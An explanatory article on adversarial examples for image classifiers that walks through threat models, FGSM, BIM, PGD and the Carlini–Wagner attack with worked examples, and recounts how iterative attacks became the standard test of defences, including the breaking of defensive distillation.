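# Why iterative gradient attacks such as PGD became the standard test of adversarial defences

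## What it means to test a defence by attacking it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph of a pig with faint noise added. People still see a pig, but the network labels the picture an airliner. A defence is any change to a model or its training that is meant to make such attacks fail. Researchers usually judge a defence by attacking it and counting the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. The count depends on the attack as much as on the defence, so researchers had to agree on which attacks a defence must face. Between 2016 and 2019, the expected attack changed from one that takes a single calculated step to one that repeats the step, above all projected gradient descent (PGD).

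### What a classifier computes

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and returns a score for each class. A colour image of h by w pixels is a list of 3hw numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its images are 32 by 32 pixels, so each is a list of 3,072 numbers.

Researchers call the scores logits. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one and serve as probabilities. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

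The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output is. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. In the example, the loss is about 0.41 if the first class is correct and about 2.41 if the third is.

Training lowers a model's average loss by adjusting its weights, the numbers inside the model. For each weight, the gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training uses the gradient to move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then recomputes the gradient and repeats.

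An attacker can use the same calculation on the image. The attacker leaves the weights alone, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and so learns for each of the 3,072 numbers whether raising or lowering it would make the model more wrong. Mądry and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y)

where θ stands for the fixed weights, x for the image, y for its correct label, δ for the change and Δ for the set of changes that the attacker may make.

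Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack, because an attacker can choose tiny changes that add up to a large effect. A linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, shows how. If the attacker moves every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the output rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.03, it rises by about 0.92. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the output by less than 0.02. Many neural networks consist of linear operations joined by ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such networks are piecewise linear, and one hypothesis is that the same accumulation makes them vulnerable.

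### What the attacker may do

Testing a defence requires a threat model, which defines what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence itself. Without one, the claim that a defence works could be either impossible to refute by experiment or trivial to refute, since an attacker with no limits can replace the whole picture.

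An attacker may aim for any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). Most work in this field assumes white-box access, meaning the attack can use the model's architecture, weights and gradients. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this a very strong assumption and justify it as a way to test against the worst case. The assumption also follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands attackers who know less, but the reverse does not hold.

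Real attackers often use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing-page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images instead of computing gradients. A white-box test therefore measures how badly a model can fail, but not how often attackers will make it fail.

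That leaves the size of the change, which researchers measure with a norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three in common use:

- **ℓ∞** is the largest change to any single number in the image. Every pixel may change, but none by more than the limit.
- **ℓ2** is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images: the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It allows a large change in a few places or a slight one everywhere.
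- **ℓ0** is the number of pixels that differ, however much each one changes.

The limit is called the perturbation budget, ε. A common setting for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Computers usually store a colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a range from 0 to 1, so this budget lets each value move by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. A pixel with red 120, green 64 and blue 200 may end up with red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72 and blue from 192 to 208. The eye hardly notices such changes, but they allow 17 options for each value that isn't close to 0 or 255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so if none is close to either end, it has 17^3,072 permitted versions, a number with 3,780 digits, which is far too many for anyone to try them all.

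Budgets in different norms are not interchangeable. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, well outside an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Moving a single value by half its range stays within that ℓ2 budget but far exceeds the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A robustness figure therefore can't be interpreted without its norm and ε.

None of these norms closely matches human perception, as Carlini and Wagner concede. Carlini and colleagues call this family of threat models highly limited, but defend it because it is precise and because a model that fails under such small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

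### Why a failed attack proves so little

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. Evaluators would like to know worst-case accuracy, the share that the model classifies correctly under *every* change within the budget. If the model classifies an input correctly under every permitted change, it also does so under the one the attack finds. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and it may be much higher.

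Suppose a model classifies 100 test images correctly. A weak attack breaks 30 of them, and the developers report a robust accuracy of 70%. Someone else runs a stronger attack with the same budget and breaks 55, which lowers the figure to 45%. The defence was never 70% robust, and its true robust accuracy may be below 45%, since a third attack might break more. If the weak attack had broken five images that the stronger one missed, the two together would have broken 60, and robust accuracy would be at most 40%.

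An image that fools the model is proof of a failure, because anyone can feed it to the model and see the wrong answer. An image that survives shows only that this particular attack failed. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because establishing it would require showing that no attack works. Ordinary accuracy is much easier to measure, since a few hundred random samples give a fair estimate of an average. But random samples are a poor way to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, while an attacker who searches for one may find it quickly.

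Switching from a weak attack to a strong one can reverse a comparison between two networks. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, attacked undefended networks at ε = 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Two of their CIFAR-10 networks differed only in batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales the signals inside a network. They then corrected two faults in how the attacks compute gradients, one of which appears when the loss is almost zero, and reran the attacks on the images where the first attempts had failed.

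| Attack | Accuracy without batch normalisation | Accuracy with batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.75% | 87.09% |
| One gradient step | 19.50% | 28.66% |
| Many steps (PGD) | 2.55% | 6.26% |
| One gradient step, corrected | 8.74% | 6.89% |
| Many steps (PGD), corrected | 1.67% | 0.07% |

The results of the corrected attacks suggest that batch normalisation hurts robustness. The first three rows alone would suggest that it helps, but the networks were the same throughout, and the apparent advantage came from the attacks.

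### Why researchers do not simply prove robustness

The alternative to attacking is to prove, for a given image, that no change within the budget can alter the answer. Carlini and Wagner describe a proof as giving a lower bound on robustness and an attack as giving an upper bound, which is of little use if the attack is weak. Proof is the sounder method, but it can require too much computation. Each ReLU in a network is either on or off, and a verifier may have to consider both states of every unit that the permitted changes could switch, so each such unit can double the number of cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids very long running times in the worst case. The networks it verified had 300 ReLUs each. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed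 Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs by first ruling out the units that no permitted change could switch. For one classifier of handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, it found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none exist for the rest.

Verification has improved a great deal since then, but mostly on networks built to be easy to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, November 2026) reported results for six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. A leading verifier spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 checks and left 2,994 unfinished. For one CIFAR-10 network, the verifier proved robustness for 35.49% of test images at ε = 8/255 and ran out of time on another 1.34%, so the network's worst-case accuracy lies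 between 35.49% and 36.83%. No attack can guarantee such a range. But the same network classified only 57.19% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 91.65% for an ordinary network in Lee and Chandrakasan's experiments. For vision transformers, a more complicated kind of network, the competition used models cut down to two or three layers and a budget of only 1/255.

For most large networks, then, an attack is the only practical test. Even verifiers use attacks. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant in the 2026 competition, runs PGD first and attempts a proof only if PGD finds no adversarial example, because a single example is enough to disprove robustness.

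### The need for a common test

Attacks are also used to build defences. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the current model with altered versions of each batch of images, then adjusts the model's weights to lower its loss on those images, keeping their correct labels. Vassilev and colleagues count this among the few kinds of defence that have proved resilient, though it requires extra computation and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. A developer who trains with a weak attack and then tests with the same one may get a high score that is little evidence of robustness.

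The same danger exists wherever the people who propose a defence also choose the attack. They have reason to hope the attack fails, and a careless attack makes a defence look better than a careful one does. When each team chooses its own attack, readers cannot tell whether a difference between two published figures comes from the defences or from the attacks. A shared attack removes part of that problem if it is strong enough to bring the bound close to the defence's true robustness and fast enough to run on thousands of images. But some defences make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples, a fault called gradient masking, and Carlini and colleagues insist that every defence should also face attacks designed specifically against it.

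By 2017 there were several candidates for the shared part of the test, the attack that every defence should have to face. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step and needs very little computation. The basic iterative method (BIM) and PGD take many smaller steps. The Carlini–Wagner attack is also iterative, but it searches for the smallest change to the input that makes the model misclassify it.

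## How the attacks work, step by step

All four attacks use the gradient of a loss with respect to the image. They differ in how often they compute it, where they start and what they optimise.

### The fast gradient sign method

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derived FGSM from the hypothesis that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. If so, an attacker can treat the loss as linear, solve that easier problem exactly and expect the resulting perturbation to fool the network.

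Near the original image x, the loss is approximately

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

where δᵢ is the change to the i-th value in the image and gᵢ is the gradient for that value. The attacker wants the largest possible sum with every δᵢ between −ε and ε. No term contains two different δs, and the ℓ∞ budget limits each one separately, so the attacker can choose them one at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε. If gᵢ is negative, it is δᵢ = −ε. Either way the term adds ε|gᵢ|, and no permitted change can add more. Doing this for every value gives the attack:

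x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓ loss is the list of gradients, and sign replaces each one with +1, −1 or 0. The attack needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. In a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the target label instead and subtracts the step, which makes the target more probable.

FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient and ignores its size. Suppose an image has three values with gradients 0.6, −0.1 and 0.02, and ε is 0.03. FGSM changes the values by 0.03, −0.03 and 0.03, which raises the linear estimate of the loss by 0.0216. A change in proportion to the gradient, scaled to fit the same budget, would be 0.03, −0.005 and 0.001, and would raise the estimate by only 0.0185. FGSM's change raises it more because an ℓ∞ budget limits each value separately, so moving one value the full distance doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

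The best step is different under other norms. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, shows that under an ℓ2 budget the best step on a linear loss is a step of length ε along the gradient, ε · g/‖g‖₂. If the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm), the best step uses all of it on the single value with the largest gradient. The developers of CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks, made their PGD code stop with an error in the ℓ1 case because steps that change one value at a time are a poor basis for an iterative attack.

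The sign step is the worst possible change only when the linear estimate ranks the permitted changes correctly. That holds for logistic regression, a two-class model that computes a weighted sum and turns it into a probability. Its loss is nonlinear but always rises as the weighted sum moves towards the wrong class, so the change that maximises the linear estimate also maximises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% on FGSM images at ε = 0.25, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

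A deep network's gradient can change direction between the original image and the edge of the perturbation budget, but FGSM covers that whole distance using only the gradient at the original image.

### An example where one step fails

A loss with two adjustable values is enough to show the problem:

L(a, b) = a + 0.5b − 2ab

The original image is at (0, 0), and the attacker may change a and b by at most 1 each. The model misclassifies the image when L exceeds 2. The gradient of L is 1 − 2b with respect to a and 0.5 − 2a with respect to b.

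At the start, the gradient is (1, 0.5). Both components are positive, so FGSM raises both values by the full budget and moves the input to (1, 1). The linear estimate of the loss there is 1.5, but the actual loss is 1 + 0.5 − 2 = −0.5. This is below the starting loss of 0, so the attack has improved the model's answer.

The term −2ab causes the failure. It has no effect on the gradient at (0, 0), but it lowers the loss when a and b move in the same direction. The attacker should have raised a and lowered b. At (1, −1) the loss is 1 − 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, and the model misclassifies the image. An evaluator who ran only FGSM would have counted this image as robust.

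### The basic iterative method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, extended FGSM by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

x₀ = x

xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, xₙ, y)) )

The step size is α, and Clip moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest end of that range. With colour values from 0 to 255, the range runs from x − ε to x + ε, cut off at 0 and 255. At ε = 8, a pixel value that began at 250 must stay between 242 and 255. A value at the edge can move back inwards if its gradient later changes sign.

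With steps of 0.3, BIM solves the two-variable example:

| Step | Gradient used | New point | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.27 |
| 2 | (0.4, −0.1) | (0.6, 0) | 0.60 |
| 3 | (1, −0.7) | (0.9, −0.3) | 1.29 |
| 4 | (1.6, −1.3) | (1, −0.6) | 1.90 |
| 5 | (2.2, −1.5) | (1, −0.9) | 2.35 |
| 6 | (2.8, −1.5) | (1, −1) | 2.50 |

BIM's first step is in the same direction as FGSM's. After that step, a has passed 0.25 and the gradient for b has turned negative, so the attack begins to lower b. The fourth step would take a to 1.2, so the clip returns it to 1. The model misclassifies the image from the fifth step on, and the sixth step reaches the highest loss within the budget. Further steps would go outside the budget, and the clip would undo them.

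Small steps help because the linear estimate is more accurate over short distances. Over FGSM's step of 1, the estimate is wrong by 2. Over BIM's first step of 0.3, the estimate is 0.45 and the true loss is 0.27, an error of 0.18. The error grows with the square of the step length, so a step a tenth as long has a hundredth of the error.

Repeating the step achieves nothing here unless the steps are smaller. If α were 1, BIM would move from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where both gradients are negative, and then back to (0, 0), repeating this cycle for as long as it ran.

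Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1, so each step changed every pixel value by one level out of 255. They ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which gives 10 steps at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. They chose this rule as a rough compromise between taking enough steps to reach the edge of the budget and keeping the computation manageable. It leaves little room for changes of direction. At ε = 8, a pixel value that moves one step the wrong way and nine the right way ends exactly at the edge, but one that moves two steps the wrong way stops short of it.

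They also introduced a targeted version for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. An untargeted attack on ImageNet may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. The targeted version aims for the class the network rates as least likely for the original image, which usually produces a more striking mistake.

### Projected gradient descent

PGD is older than adversarial examples. It is a general method for optimising a function over a restricted set: take a gradient step, and if it leaves the set, move to the nearest point inside. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, applied it to the attacker's problem, both to test networks and to train them within a min-max formulation. Their attack works as follows:

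1. Pick a random starting point x⁰, with every point in the budget equally likely.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and move every value by α along its sign.
3. Project the result back into the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

As a formula, one step is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where Π is the projection, which returns the nearest permitted point. For an ℓ∞ budget, projecting means clipping each value separately, exactly as BIM does. For an ℓ2 budget, it means shortening a change that is too long without altering its direction. A change of (3, 4) has length 5, so with a budget of 1 it becomes (0.6, 0.8). Implementations also keep every value within the range of a valid image.

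For handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 levels, they used 7 steps of 2 levels during training and 20 steps of the same size for their hardest test. A value that starts at one edge of the allowed CIFAR-10 range must move 16 levels to reach the other. Seven steps cover at most 14 levels, so the training attack can fall short, but 20 steps cover up to 40, which allows for changes of direction.

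A random start can make the attack fail. Suppose PGD starts the two-variable example at (−0.5, 0.8), again with steps of 0.3. The gradient there is (−0.6, 1.5), so the attack lowers a and raises b. It moves to (−0.8, 1), where the loss is 1.3, and then to (−1, 1), where the loss is 1.5. The gradient now points out of the budget in both variables, so the projection undoes every further step. The attack has reached a local maximum, a point where no small permitted move raises the loss. The loss is still below 2, so the attack fails.

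Taking more steps from this start would not help, and following the gradient itself instead of its sign would lead to the same corner. Evaluators can instead use a restart, which means running the attack again from another random point and keeping the best result. In this example, with very small steps, starts above the line b = a + 0.25 end at (−1, 1), where the attack fails, and starts below it end at (1, −1), where it succeeds. About 38% of the square lies above the line, so one random start fails about 38% of the time, two both fail about 15% of the time, and five all fail less than 1% of the time. Real images have thousands of values and nobody knows these proportions in advance, so evaluators have to measure how much restarts improve the attack.

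BIM succeeds every time in this example, although it always starts at the original image. Random starts can still help, because the original image can be a bad place to compute a gradient. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* describes how this can happen in adversarial training. If the training attack always starts at the original image, the network may learn a loss that is nearly flat at that point but steep a short distance away. A random start moves the attack off the flat spot.

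An attack can get stuck at a local maximum even when the logits are linear. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) describes such a case, a classifier with one input variable and three classes. Within the perturbation budget, only one wrong class's logit can exceed the correct one, and it does so near the left edge of the allowed range. The attack maximises the highest wrong logit minus the correct logit. This difference also rises towards the right edge, where the other wrong logit approaches the correct one but never reaches it. A run that starts to the right of the original input therefore moves to the right edge and fails. With one random start, the attack succeeds half the time. With two, at least one succeeds 75% of the time.

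### Why BIM and PGD are almost the same algorithm

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the BIM and PGD formulas are identical, because projecting means clipping. The two attacks differ in where they start. BIM starts at the original image, so it gives the same result every time it attacks the same model, and restarting it is pointless. PGD can benefit from restarts because it starts at a random point. FGSM is BIM with a single step of size ε.

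BIM and PGD are so similar that CleverHans uses the same code for both, with a setting that turns the random start on or off. *Gradient-based attacks*, the documentation for the Foolbox attack library, describes BIM as PGD without a random start. Mądry and colleagues credited the repeated sign step to earlier work by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, and described it as essentially PGD.

The name "projected gradient descent" fits the usual attack only loosely, because the attacker climbs the loss. Cevher (2024), in *Mathematics of Data*, calls "descent" incorrect for that reason, though the term is accurate if the attacker is described as minimising the negative of the loss. Cevher also distinguishes the textbook method, which moves along the gradient itself, from the repeated sign steps that practitioners prefer. Mądry and colleagues used sign steps because the step size is easier to choose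 when each input value moves by α regardless of the gradient's size. A sign step is also the best move within a box of half-width α when the loss is linear, by the same derivation as for FGSM. The linear estimate is more reliable here because the step is shorter.

"PGD" is therefore better understood as a family of attacks than as one fixed procedure. Gowal and colleagues write it as a general recipe in which the evaluator chooses each of these parts:

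- **The loss.** The attacker wants a wrong answer, but whether an answer is right or wrong usually stays the same under a tiny change, so it provides no useful gradient. The attack climbs a substitute, such as cross-entropy or the highest wrong logit minus the correct one.
- **The optimiser.** This is the rule that turns a gradient into a step, such as taking its sign, together with the schedule of step sizes. The step size may stay constant, shrink on a fixed plan or adapt to the attack's progress.
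- **The number of steps** in each run.
- **The number of restarts.** The attack checks every point it visits and keeps the most successful one, and it can stop as soon as the model gives a wrong answer.

Two evaluations can both report "PGD accuracy" even if all their attack settings differ. To reproduce the result, a reader needs those settings as well as the norm and ε.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

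Carlini and Wagner began with a different problem. Given an image x and a target class t, they looked for the smallest change that makes the network answer t:

minimise D(x, x + δ), subject to C(x + δ) = t and every value of x + δ lying between 0 and 1

D is the distance in the chosen norm and C is the network's answer. Gradient methods cannot handle the condition C(x + δ) = t directly, because it is simply true or false. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a penalty that falls gradually as the target class catches up with its rivals:

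f(x′) = max( highest logit of any class except t − logit of t, −κ )

Suppose the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the attacker's target is the second class. The highest rival is ahead by 1, so f = 1. If the attack changes the first two logits to 1.5 and 1.6, the target leads by 0.1 and the network picks it. The constant κ sets the lead at which the penalty stops falling. With κ = 0, which Carlini and Wagner used for their main attacks, it stops once the target draws level. With κ = 5, it keeps falling until the target is 5 ahead, which produces a more confident mistake.

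For the ℓ2 norm, the attack then minimises the squared distance plus the penalty:

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, keeping the change small matters more than changing the answer, and the attack stops before the image is misclassified. If c is too large, the attack follows the steepest route to a wrong answer and changes the image more than necessary. On handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and that above 1 it always succeeded but found larger changes. They use a binary search to find the smallest c that works, raising c after a failure, lowering it after a success, and narrowing the range each time.

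The two-variable example shows why there is a smallest c that works. Without the budget, the attack minimises a² + b² + c · f, where f is 2 − L while the loss L is below 2 and zero otherwise. At c = 0.5, the minimum is at (0.25, 0), where the loss is 0.25. At c = 0.8, it is at about (0.67, −0.33), where the loss is 0.94. At c ≈ 0.87, the minimum reaches the boundary where L = 2, at about (1.01, −0.66), and larger values of c leave it there. That point's ℓ2 distance from the start is 1.20, the shortest distance to any misclassified point.

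The penalty uses logits because probabilities make c almost impossible to set. A network usually assigns so much probability to its answer on the original image that a small change hardly affects the probability of the target class, while the same change near the decision boundary affects it strongly. For one probability-based penalty, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, a ratio of about 500,000. A c large enough to move the attack away from the original image is therefore far too large near the adversarial example. Logits change at a much steadier rate between the two.

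The attack must also keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. Clipping after each step can interfere with optimisers that carry information from one step to the next, because it moves the point without their taking that into account. Carlini and Wagner therefore optimise a new variable w for each pixel value, and set

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The tanh function lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel value always lies between 0 and 1. For example, w = 0 gives 0.5, w = 2 gives 0.98, and w = −2 gives 0.02. The optimiser can change w freely without producing an invalid image.

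Carlini and Wagner chose the Adam optimiser for its speed. Adam is common in training neural networks and adjusts the step for each variable using running averages of past gradients and their squares. The search can still end in a poor local minimum, so they also run it from several random points near the original image, much as PGD uses restarts. Finally, they round each pixel value to one of the 256 levels that an image file can store. The changes are so small that rounding can undo the misclassification. If so, the attack adjusts individual pixel values until the image is misclassified again.

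All this takes a lot of computation. When Carlini and Wagner compared penalties, they tried 20 values of c with 10,000 Adam steps for each, which comes to 200,000 gradient computations for one image and one target, compared with 20 for a 20-step PGD run. They found that 1,000 steps usually came close to the final result, but even 20 runs of that length need 20,000 gradient computations.

The ℓ0 and ℓ∞ versions need further adjustments because gradient descent works badly on those norms. For ℓ0, the attack runs the ℓ2 version, finds the pixel whose change contributes least to the misclassification, and fixes that pixel at its original value. It repeats this until the ℓ2 version fails with the remaining pixels. For ℓ∞, only the largest change affects the distance, so gradient descent can shrink one change while another grows to replace it. The attack instead penalises every change above a threshold,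 and lowers the threshold by 10% each time all the changes fall below it.

### Fixed budgets and smallest changes

FGSM, BIM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks, in which the evaluator chooses ε and the attack tries to make the model fail within that limit. Minimum-distance attacks have no ε and search for the nearest misclassified image. Chan describes the Carlini–Wagner attack as a soft version of a minimum-distance attack, because it penalises a correct answer rather than forbidding it.

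For a two-class linear model under the ℓ∞ norm, fixed-budget and minimum-distance attacks differ only in step length. Both move every input value in the direction that favours the wrong class. The fixed-budget attack moves each value by ε, while the minimum-distance attack moves it just far enough to reach the boundary. That distance is the model's score divided by the sum of its absolute weights. If the model has 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and the correct class leads by a score of 0.6, the distance is 0.6/30.72 ≈ 0.0195, or about 5 levels out of 255. A budget of 4 levels is therefore too small to change the answer, but a budget of 8 is enough.

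Croce and Hein (2019) point out in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that a single run of a minimum-distance attack gives robust accuracy at every budget. Suppose the attack fools a model on five images with changes of 2, 5, 7, 11 and 20 levels. Robust accuracy under that attack is 80% at a budget of 4 levels, 40% at 8 and 20% at 16. PGD would need a separate run for each budget. The distances are only upper bounds, since a better search might find a smaller change.

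If everyone has agreed on ε in advance, much of that information is unnecessary. The evaluator only needs to know whether the model fails within that budget, and any one failure is enough to show that it does. A fixed-budget attack uses all its computation to look for such a failure and doesn't have to search for c.

A minimum-distance search still has to use the same norm as the budget. In the two-variable example, the nearest misclassified point in the ℓ2 norm is (1.01, −0.66), just outside an ℓ∞ budget of 1. An evaluator who checked only that point would conclude that the attack had failed, although (1, −1) is within the budget and fools the model. A minimum-distance search in the ℓ∞ norm would end at about (0.88, −0.88), well within the budget.

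Evaluators can also combine the two designs, which makes the label "CW" ambiguous in published results. Mądry and colleagues used PGD to optimise the loss that Carlini and Wagner had suggested, within a fixed ℓ∞ budget, and reported the results as CW. Their version did not search over c or look for the smallest change.

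## The historical record: how iterative attacks became the expected test, 2013 to 2019

The first attacks on neural networks were iterative and the single-step attack came later, so the change that began in 2016 was partly a return to an older approach. Most of the evidence for this change comes from papers published at the time. Some of the explanations come from a participant looking back in 2022, and deserve more caution.

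### The first attacks

By 2013, security researchers had spent about ten years attacking simpler models, mostly linear classifiers. That year, two papers, one by Battista Biggio and colleagues and the other by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, showed that neural networks were vulnerable too. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, describe the attacks in both papers as iterative.

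Szegedy and colleagues looked for the nearest image to which the network would give a chosen wrong label t. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner write the problem they solved as

minimise c · ‖x − x′‖₂² + loss(x′, t), with every pixel value between 0 and 1

Szegedy and colleagues solved it with L-BFGS, an optimisation method that uses recent gradients to estimate how a function curves. They repeated the search with different values of c to find the one that gave the smallest successful change. The Carlini–Wagner attack has almost the same structure, but it moves c to the other term, replaces cross-entropy with a penalty on logits, and uses Adam instead of L-BFGS. Most parts of a strong attack therefore existed about three years before anyone expected evaluations to include one.

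### Cheap attacks and hand-made ones

Goodfellow and colleagues designed FGSM in 2014 to be fast, accepting larger changes to the image, but it became a common test of defences and sometimes the only one. Mądry and colleagues point to a 2015 defence whose developers tested it only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, with pixel values between 0 and 1. An attacker who can change every pixel by up to 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. If there are ten equally common classes, a classifier can classify at most 10% of these grey images correctly, so the reported accuracy was at least 60 percentage points too high.

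Nicolas Papernot and colleagues designed the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) by hand to change as few pixels as possible. For every pair of pixels, it uses gradients to estimate how much changing the pair would raise the target class's logit (α) and how much it would change the sum of the other logits (β). Among pairs with positive α and negative β, it picks the one with the largest −αβ and turns both pixels fully on or off. It repeats this until the network gives the target label or the attack has changed more than 112 pixels, about 14% of a handwritten-digit image.

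JSMA is iterative and uses gradients, but it greedily picks the pair of pixels that looks best at each step, without planning ahead. Carlini and Wagner found that on MNIST's handwritten digits it changed 56 pixels on average, compared with 16 for their own ℓ0 attack. JSMA was also too slow for large images because it checks every pair of colour values at each step. An ImageNet picture of 299 by 299 pixels has about 268,000 colour values, so each step takes about 2³⁶ operations.

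By the middle of 2016, researchers could also use BIM and DeepFool. DeepFool treats the network as linear, steps towards the nearest class boundary and repeats. Developers could test a defence with any of these attacks, and many chose FGSM or JSMA.

### Defensive distillation

The defence that exposed the problem was defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues presented at a leading security conference in 2016. It changes how a network trains and leaves its structure alone:

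1. Train a first network, dividing its logits by a constant T, called the temperature, before the softmax.
2. Run this network on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. An image of a 7 might get 80% for "seven" and 20% for "one".
3. Train a second network of the same size on those probabilities, again at temperature T.
4. Use the second network with T = 1.

The recorded probabilities contain more information than a single correct label. Researchers hoped this extra information would keep the second network from overfitting and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples might lie. In the first results, defensive distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. On MNIST, JSMA succeeded 91% of the time at T = 1, 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

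Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, then added an FGSM test on all 10,000 MNIST test images at ε = 0.3. The attack fooled an ordinary network 88.03% of the time and a network distilled at T = 100 less than 1.5% of the time. They reported this alongside the original JSMA result, in which distillation cut the attack's success rate from 97% to 0.45%. Defensive distillation had now withstood both FGSM, which takes a single step, and JSMA, which takes many.

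Papernot and McDaniel's report is dated 19 July 2016. Carlini and Wagner (2016) had broken the defence earlier that month in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. The report does not cite them.

### Why the attacks failed

During training, the second network's logits are divided by T before the softmax, so the network has to make them about T times larger to match the recorded probabilities. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of the logits for each image and got an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. After training, the division is removed and these large logits go straight into the softmax.

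Suppose the correct class has a logit of 10 and another class has −100, a gap of 110. With T = 100, the gap shrinks to 1.1, and the correct class is about three times as probable as the other. With T = 1, the other class's probability is e⁻¹¹⁰, or roughly 10⁻⁴⁸. The smallest positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds this probability to zero. If every other class is as far behind, the correct class gets a probability of exactly 1.

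This removes the gradient. For each class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit is the class's probability, minus 1 if the class is correct. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the first class correct, the three gradients are about −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. In the distilled network, the correct class has probability 1 and the others have probability 0, so all the gradients are 0. The gradient for each pixel is a weighted sum of these gradients, so it is also 0. FGSM takes the sign of 0 and returns the original image, and L-BFGS stops without making progress.

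Extra steps would not have helped, because repeating a step of zero leaves the image unchanged. BIM with the same loss would have failed for the same reason.

Distillation left the adversarial examples in place. Dividing all the logits by 100 doesn't change which one is highest, so a distilled network gives the same answers at T = 1 and T = 100, and the same images fool it at both. An attacker can therefore divide the logits by 100 again, compute a useful gradient, and use the resulting image against the deployed network.

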